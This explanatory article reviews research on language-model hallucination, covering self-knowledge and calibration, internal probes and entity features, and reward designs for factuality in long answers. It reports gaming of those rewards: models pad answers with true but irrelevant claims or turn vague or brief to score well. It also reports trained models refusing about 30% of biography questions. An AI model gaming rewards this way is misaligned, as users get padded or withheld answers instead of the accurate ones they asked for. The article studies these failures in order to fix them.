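According to The Decoder, Schulman said in his talk that models seem able to estimate whether they know an answer, at least for simple questions. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues had tested this at Anthropic for *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using models with up to 52 billion parameters, mostly without preference training.

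In one method, the model answers a question and then labels its own answer true or false. The probability it gives to "true" serves as its confidence. Without examples, this probability was usually near 50%. With 20 worked examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers in general. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question also helped, mainly when the answers were short.

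In the other method, the model predicts how likely it is to be right before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and recorded how many were right. They then added an extra output to the model and trained that output to predict the model's success rate from the question alone. The table shows the results as AUROC, which is the probability that a question the model usually gets right receives a higher score than one it usually gets wrong. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. The yes-or-no signal in the example above has an AUROC of 0.75.

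| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on everything except school maths |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Models are good at telling when they do not know the answer to a trivia question, which supports Schulman's claim. But a model that learned to recognise its own ignorance on trivia did little better than chance at recognising it on stories and school maths. It did better on arithmetic, presumably because difficult sums are easy to spot.

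That exception raises a doubt about the trivia result, since the model may have learned which questions are difficult for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues checked this by comparing two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each model was only slightly better at predicting its own success than the other's, so the predictions partly reflect the model's own knowledge.

Kadavath and colleagues also examined a model after RLHF. It looked badly calibrated, but dividing the log odds of every prediction by 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. This adjustment turns a confidence of 95% into 76%. The same adjustment could not have worked for all predictions if preference training had erased the difference between likely and unlikely answers. On those tests, the training seems to have exaggerated the model's confidence but left the underlying information in place. Kadavath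 and colleagues warn that more intensive training might do damage that no such adjustment can undo.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for the signal in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict, for example, whether a statement is true. In a guest lecture at Stanford, *Towards More Truthful LLMs*, Mitchell (2023) describes a probe by Burns and colleagues that needs no labelled examples. It searches the activations for a quantity that behaves as truth should, meaning that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1 and one of them is close to zero. This probe was at least as accurate as asking the model directly, which suggests that models hold some information about truth that their answers don't use.

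A model can recognise an unfamiliar subject, such as the name of a person absent from its training data, more easily than a false statement. A wrong birthday looks as plausible as the right one, which is why Kalai and colleagues expect pretrained models to make such errors.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal features that distinguish names a model knows from names it doesn't. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. They then searched the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few active features out of many thousands. One feature responded to known names such as "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another to unknown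 names such as "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and "20 Angry Men".

These features also influence what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller Gemma model, it refused almost every question about unfamiliar names and even one about a famous player. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, refusals dropped sharply. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

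The researchers found the features in the pretrained model, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. Pretraining had therefore already produced the signal, and later training connected it to abstention. This suggests that better rewards could help fix hallucination.

Anthropic found a similar mechanism in one of its own chat models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes circuits that determine whether the model answers or declines, based on whether a name is familiar. The model declines by default, and features for known names suppress that refusal. This can go wrong when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. A review of the paper gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher whose name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the facts to answer. DeepSeek-V3's invented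 birthdays for Adam Kalai could have the same cause, since a published researcher's name appears on the web much more often than his date of birth.

Things other than knowledge can activate these features. In an experiment published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, asking the model to play a small child strengthened its "I don't know" feature, even though it normally knew the answer.

A signal for familiar names does not necessarily predict wrong answers, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict errors on questions a chat model answers rather than declines. In an earlier Gemma model, the best single feature had an AUROC of 0.73, which is useful but modest. In ordinary text, this feature activates on phrases such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". A model's answers about its own knowledge do not always match these internal signals. When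 the researchers asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew an unfamiliar name, it leaned towards "yes".

### Confident errors

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary, after grouping those that mean the same thing. In an example from Mitchell, a model gives the answer "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Counting these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33, which better reflects how little doubt there is about the city.

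The method misses mistakes that a model keeps repeating, like those Huang and colleagues found. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, studied errors that are especially hard to detect. They paired similar scientists, wrote descriptions that fitted both except for one decisive fact, and asked models which scientist each description matched. They also asked two separate questions to check whether the model knew the decisive fact about each scientist.

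The table shows results for 2,925 descriptions, with models set to reason a little or a lot. Picking at random would give an error rate of 50%.

| Model | Error rate, little → more reasoning | Errors where the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% → 6.2% | 61% → 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% → 10.6% | 55% → 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% → 10.3% | 58% → 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% → 3.2% | 78% → 80% |

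The model got both separate questions wrong in at most 5.5% of errors. Missing knowledge still matters, because every model erred more often when it had missed at least one of the facts. Some of the right answers to the separate questions may also have been luck. But a large share of these errors came from failing to use a fact that the model could state when asked. In these cases, a signal that the model knows about both scientists would be correct even though its answer was wrong.

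None of Schulman's three explanations accounts well for such errors. Longer reasoning removed most of them for Claude and DeepSeek. Gemini's low error rate should be treated with some caution because the researchers used Gemini to write the questions.

Hu and colleagues tried to detect errors on the same task in Llama 3.1 8B. Three probes of its activations had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.66, and three methods based on uncertainty, including semantic entropy, scored between 0.53 and 0.58. A checker given both scientists' full profiles reached 0.99, but it did not depend on the model's own knowledge. The test was deliberately hard, with confusable pairs and no option to abstain, so the scores probably understate how well these methods work on ordinary questions. They do show that when a model is confidently wrong, its activations can contain very little evidence of the error that a probe can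 use.

### Training on self-assessment

If the signal exists but models report it badly, training might help. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. A model that gets 90% of questions right can look self-aware by claiming to know everything, so the researchers used a measure that corrects for this:

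d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

H is the share of correctly answered questions that the model claimed to know, and F is the same share for the questions it got wrong. Φ⁻¹ converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that claims knowledge equally often whether its answers are right or wrong has a d′ of 0, and Park and colleagues regard a d′ of 1 as moderate. H and F in the table are calculated from their published rates.

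| Model | Right answers | Claimed to know, when right (H) | Claimed to know, when wrong (F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36% | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, after training | 51% | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

Even strong models from late 2025 claimed to know the answers to more than half of the questions they got wrong. These claims carry information about whether an answer is correct, but a developer who used them to decide when a model should abstain would let most of the errors through.

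To train the Qwen model, Park and colleagues made many copies of it with small random changes to the weights. Each copy scored one point for a right answer and another for correctly predicting whether its answer would be right. They then shifted the original model's weights towards those of the copies that scored well, and repeated the process. Afterwards, the AUROC of the model's confidence was about 0.75, the same as for the rough signal in the opening example.

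An experiment with invented facts suggests that the training improved the model's access to its own knowledge, not only its sense of which questions are hard. The researchers taught a smaller Qwen model half of a set of facts about fictional events, then trained its self-assessment on ordinary trivia. On questions about the fictional events, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. The model had got only about 1% of these questions right before learning the facts, so it could hardly have used general difficulty to identify the ones it now knew.

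Park and colleagues also tested abstention by telling the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, an instruction that had not appeared in training. They report the share of right answers and the share of responses that matched the model's knowledge. If every abstention counts as a match, as their definition suggests, the figures imply the following changes.

| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Abstained, before → after |
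|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 38% → 36% | 48% → 35% | 14% → 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 35% → 41% | 40% → 22% | 25% → 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50% → 57% | 40% → 33% | 11% → 10% |

Training on self-assessment therefore led the two smaller models to abstain more. The largest one made fewer errors because it answered more questions correctly, not because it abstained more. All three still gave wrong answers to between a fifth and slightly over a third of the questions.

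Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to state a confidence that matches how consistently they give the same answer. During training, the model also predicts how well its stated confidence will match its consistency. If a response matches better than average, training strengthens it by up to twice as much when the prediction is accurate.

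After training on 2,000 questions about obscure subjects, the models improved on all ten test sets, which included maths and science. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. Without the bonus, they scored 0.77 and 0.51 respectively. The training transferred far better than the 2022 predictions, which were trained on trivia.

However, the target was consistency, not truth, so a model that gives the same false answer every time would earn a high score for stating it with full confidence. With the bonus, the squared error between consistency and actual accuracy rose from 0.20 to 0.26 for Llama but fell from 0.26 to 0.19 for Qwen. Liu and colleagues expect better self-assessment to support abstention but did not test this. Unlike their bonus, RLCR rewards confidence that matches accuracy.

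### Three kinds of failure

A user who receives an invented date can't see what went wrong inside the model. The model may lack the fact and have an internal signal that it is missing, as Gemma does for Wilson Brown. If such a model answers anyway, it is probably because training rewarded guessing, either because the penalty for errors was too small or because labellers mistook guesses for facts. Better rewards can fix this failure, since the model only has to act on a signal it already has.

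A model can also lack a fact and have no usable sign that it does, for instance when the name is familiar but the detail is obscure. Missing knowledge is then the main explanation for the error. The right penalty for wrong answers can still prevent such errors, but only by making the model decline a whole class of questions. The model loses little by declining if it would get only a few of them right. But if it would get 60% right and the threshold for answering is 75%, it gives up 60 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 40 wrong ones.

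In the remaining case, the model has learned something false. This can be a common misconception or a stranger error. The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that Gemma confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when the prompt is in Arabic. Manipulating its familiarity features worked on this false fact too, so those features do not indicate whether what the model has learned is true.

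A larger penalty for wrong answers does little to stop a model from stating a false belief, because its estimate of being right is already above any reasonable threshold for answering. This is only loosely a case of missing knowledge, since the model does have an answer. Accurate labels can correct the belief if the question comes up in training, but labellers who share the misconception will reinforce it. Label errors therefore explain why preference training leaves some false beliefs in place, but not where those beliefs came from.

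Asking the model the same question several times only partly separates these failures. Varying answers suggest that the model was guessing and could have detected it. An answer that never changes may be a false belief or a weak guess that later training made more probable. To tell which, researchers would need the probabilities the pretrained model gave to the same answers, which companies rarely publish for their chat models.

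## Do the explanations hold for long answers?

Most of the experiments so far used questions with a one-fact answer, such as a name or a date, but chat users often get several paragraphs. According to The Decoder, Schulman said that completely wrong answers are extremely rare at this length. A long answer usually mixes true and false information. An extreme case is a program with one error in 100 lines. Other answers mislead the reader without saying anything strictly false. Preference training compares whole answers, so the model learns which answer was worse but not which sentence made it worse.

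### How to score a mixed answer

Suppose one answer makes 19 true claims and 1 false one, while a shorter answer makes 10 true claims and no false ones. The table shows their scores under four rules. An extra claim raises the expected score when its probability of being true exceeds the threshold in the last column.

| Scoring rule | 19 true, 1 false | 10 true | An extra claim pays if its chance of being true is |
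|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction correct | 0.95 | 1.00 | above the answer's current accuracy |
| Number of true claims | 19 | 10 | above 0 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 1 | never high enough |
| True claims, minus 0.5 for every claim | 9 | 5 | above 50% |

A model can game the fraction correct by being brief, since a single safe claim scores 1.00. It can also pad its answer with obvious truths. Adding 80 of them to the longer answer raises its score from 0.95 to 0.99 and leaves the false claim in place. Counting true claims is the long-answer version of a binary reward, and it encourages a worse kind of padding, because even a claim with a 1% chance of being true adds to the expected score.

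All-or-nothing scoring rewards brevity most strongly. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with 20 claims has a 36% chance of being free of errors, an answer with 10 claims has a 60% chance, and an answer with no claims always passes. This scoring also gives an answer with one error the same score as an answer with twenty.

The fourth rule, from *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), subtracts a fixed penalty for every claim to discourage padding. This penalty acts as an answer threshold for each claim. At a penalty of 0.9, the two answers tie, because nine of the longer answer's ten extra claims are true. But none of the four rules measures whether a claim is relevant, or whether a set of true claims is misleading.

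### Checking an answer claim by claim

All these rules require counting the true claims in an answer. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, automated the counting with an existing method called FActScore. GPT-3.5 splits an answer into claims that can each be checked alone, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951". The program then looks up the relevant Wikipedia article, and a smaller model judges whether the article supports each claim. The score is the fraction of claims supported.

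They also tried a version that needs no evidence. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, a language model answers it 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of answers that match the most common one. The wording of the question matters because "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could draw the answer "basketball", which would make the model look unsure that he plays the cello.

Tian and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, ranked each pair by score, and trained Llama models on the rankings with DPO. The table shows the average number of true and false claims per answer for Llama 2 7B, as counted by FActScore.

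| Training | Biographies, true / false | Medical answers, true / false |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 11.8 / 6.8 |
| Meta's own RLHF chat model | 19.0 / 6.4 | 9.6 / 5.5 |
| DPO, claims checked against Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 12.5 / 3.5 |
| DPO, claims scored by model confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 11.4 / 4.8 |

Compared with supervised fine-tuning, checking against Wikipedia removed about 60% of the false claims from biographies and added true ones. The confidence scores removed nearly as many without outside facts, so many of those false claims were guesses that a model's own uncertainty could identify. The confidence scores were less reliable on medical questions, where Llama 1, an older model, made slightly more false claims.

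In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured how ordinary preference training affects long answers. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama 2 70B wrote biographies that averaged 21.1 true claims and 26.8 false ones. DPO on general instruction-following made its answers longer, and an AI judge preferred them to the earlier model's answers 73% of the time. But the biographies now averaged 24.6 true claims and 35.0 false ones.

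For questions that called for facts, Lin and colleagues then added comparisons that ranked answers by their fraction of correct facts, and fine-tuned the model on its own answers instead of human ones. False claims fell to 28.5, true claims rose to 25.9, and the AI judge rated the model about as useful as the one with ordinary preference training. When they started from the original fine-tuned model and used only the factual comparisons, false claims fell further, to 23.9. But true claims fell to 19.8, and the model won only 41% of comparisons with the one given ordinary preference training.

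### Reinforcement learning on checked claims

DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, while reinforcement learning needs a score for each new answer the model writes. VeriScore, a newer checker that searches the web, originally took about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut this to under five seconds, mostly by checking claims in parallel. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with the reward

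F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total. W is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards accuracy, the second detail and the third relevance. With the first term alone, the two answers in the opening example almost tie, at 0.905 for the longer one and 0.909 for the shorter. If the logarithm is natural, setting λ to just 0.01 puts the longer answer ahead.

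The table shows the effect of different weights, averaged over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often another AI judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported / unsupported per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 / 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 / 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 / 10.5 | 36.9% |
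| Accuracy and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 / 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 / 17.0 | 45.7% |

The second row of results for trained models has the highest accuracy and the lowest win rate, because the model padded its answers with true but less relevant statements. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes said that he was an immigration attorney, then recited correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding relevance largely prevented this padding. DPO with the same checker reached an accuracy of 67.8%, but its win rate was 37.8%.

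Tong Chen presented an all-or-nothing reward in an October 2025 Stanford talk, *Training Language Models to Know What They Know*. The paper behind the talk, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), calls this a binary retrieval-augmented reward. A checker compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The table compares this reward with two others on Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval tests general usefulness, using an AI judge to score answers.

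| Reward | Unsupported claims in long answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| AI judge's rating of overall quality | 65.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 53.9% |

With the all-or-nothing reward, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had removed mostly false ones. The VeriScore model, by contrast, tended to write vaguer answers that were harder to get wrong.

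The all-or-nothing reward works this well only alongside a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which keeps the answers informative. "I don't know" earns 1, the same as a right answer, so under the reward alone, answering lowers the expected reward unless the model is certain it is right. When Tong Chen and colleagues made the penalty too weak, the model produced short, uninformative answers.

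Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained without a drift penalty. They rewarded a long answer only if the reference documents supported every claim, and subtracted up to 0.2 from the reward if the answer contained too little information. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for detailed answers, Qwen3-4B's accuracy per claim rose from 89.9% to 97.3%, while the number of claims fell from 22.6 to 14.7. The average answer lost about 6.0 true claims and 1.9 false ones. This is worthwhile only if a false claim does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a true one does good, which corresponds to a threshold of 76%.

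On harder biography questions, the share of answers with no false claims rose from 5% to 44%. But answers that made no claims counted as correct, and the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of these questions. When Wang and colleagues rewarded models directly for making more claims, answers became longer and less accurate.

The two studies report different effects of partial credit. Tong Chen and colleagues found that scoring answers with VeriScore made them less useful, while Wang and colleagues found that rewarding the fraction of supported claims gave slightly better accuracy per claim than all-or-nothing scoring. Wang and colleagues did not report how partial credit affected usefulness, so their result doesn't rule out the problem Chen and colleagues found.

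### Errors by the checker

An automated checker used in place of human labellers makes mistakes of its own. Tian and colleagues had people check a sample of answers against Wikipedia. On biographies, people put accuracy at 58% before factuality training and 85% after, while FActScore gave 67% and 92%. FActScore overestimated accuracy but showed nearly the same improvement. On medical questions, people put accuracy at 66% before and 84% after, while FActScore gave 53% and 81%, overstating the gain by about 10 points.

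Small error rates add up under all-or-nothing scoring. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, an entirely true answer passes 90% of the time if it has 5 claims, but only 67% of the time if it has 20. False alarms therefore add to the incentive for short answers. Checking the whole answer for contradictions at once may avoid some of this, but it can miss an invented detail that no retrieved page mentions.

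Noise in the checker can make results worse. Lin and colleagues tried to improve their factuality score by having a model choose which sentences to check and ignoring the rest. False claims per biography rose from 30.3 to 36.8, probably because the model often chose the wrong sentences. Wang and colleagues also got worse results when they switched to a different AI judge. Xilun Chen and colleagues verified their gains only with automatic checks, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer for human verification.

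*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving a checker's verdict less weight in training when it doesn't depend on the evidence. To test this, they remove the most relevant sentences from the evidence and run the check again. If the verdict hardly changes, the checker was probably relying on something else. In a pilot with three checkers, verdicts that depended more on the evidence were more accurate. They applied the method to models' written reasoning, not to the answers users see.

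### Assigning blame within an answer

Even a perfect checker doesn't ensure that training penalizes the right parts of an answer. GRPO applies one advantage to every token in an answer, so a low score makes all its sentences less likely, including the true ones. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Qwen3-8B hallucinated when answering financial questions from supplied documents. Only 2.77% of the tokens in an average answer were hallucinated, but when the model wrote eight answers to a question, at least one contained a hallucination 94.7% of the time.

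The penalties on true sentences should partly average out, because true sentences also appear in answers that score well. But when all eight answers contain an error, the model learns nothing from an all-or-nothing reward.

Li and colleagues instead penalise only the words responsible for an error. If an answer says that revenue fell by 11.4% and only the figure is wrong, only "11.4%" is penalised. Each wrong token gets an advantage of −1, and the correct factual tokens split a positive total of the same size as the total penalty. With 3 wrong tokens and 97 correct ones, each correct token gets 3/97, or about 0.03. Without this balance, penalties alone could encourage short answers, and a fixed reward for every correct token could encourage padding.

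On three benchmarks and two model sizes, BALTO made answers more faithful to the documents than the best competing training method did, by an average of 3.1 points. A combined score for faithfulness and informativeness rose by 2.7 points. Failing to identify which parts of an answer to penalize is therefore a measurable problem, but these gains are much smaller than those from introducing claim-level checks. The earlier methods removed a large share of false claims while still scoring each answer as a whole. BALTO was also tested on questions with supplied documents, so its results may not carry over to answers from memory.

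### Label errors, penalties and missing knowledge

There is a strong argument that label errors matter more in long answers. Mitchell told a Stanford audience that people find it much harder to judge whether an answer is accurate than whether they like it, so their labels encourage truth only weakly. According to figures cited by Tian and colleagues, professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check one model-written biography. At that rate, checking four answers to each of InstructGPT's 33,000 comparison prompts would have taken nearly 20,000 hours.

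Researchers have measured the extra time, but they have mostly argued for its effect on training rather than tested it. In the study described earlier, people missed many planted errors in long factual answers, but none of these studies compared the same labellers' error rates on short and long answers. Nor did any train one model on ordinary human rankings and another on expert-checked versions of the same rankings.

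The evidence on penalties is more direct. Xilun Chen and colleagues kept the same checker and changed only the weights in the reward. Adding a strong reward for detail to the reward for accuracy and relevance raised unsupported claims from 10.8 to 17.0 per answer. In the *FLAME* experiment, ordinary preference training added false claims even though a language model had ranked the answers. The increase therefore can't be due to human labellers missing errors in those rankings, though the model could have missed some.

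An example from Tong Chen and colleagues separates the two causes more clearly. An AI judge scored an answer with a factual error lower than a fully correct one, but correcting the error raised the answer's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. The judge's scores depended far more on thorough coverage than on accuracy, so a model trained on them could score higher by adding details that might be wrong. This is only one example, but when the team trained a model on the same judge's ratings, the share of unsupported claims also rose.

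Missing knowledge still matters in long answers, and training a model to prefer more accurate answers can make the problem worse. In a pilot study, Lin and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B access to retrieved documents, which raised the accuracy of its biographies from 39% to 55%. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer these biographies to the ones it wrote from memory. False claims per biography rose to 34.9, compared with 23.7 after supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of text. This looks like the effect Schulman predicted for supervised fine-tuning, but here it came from preference training.
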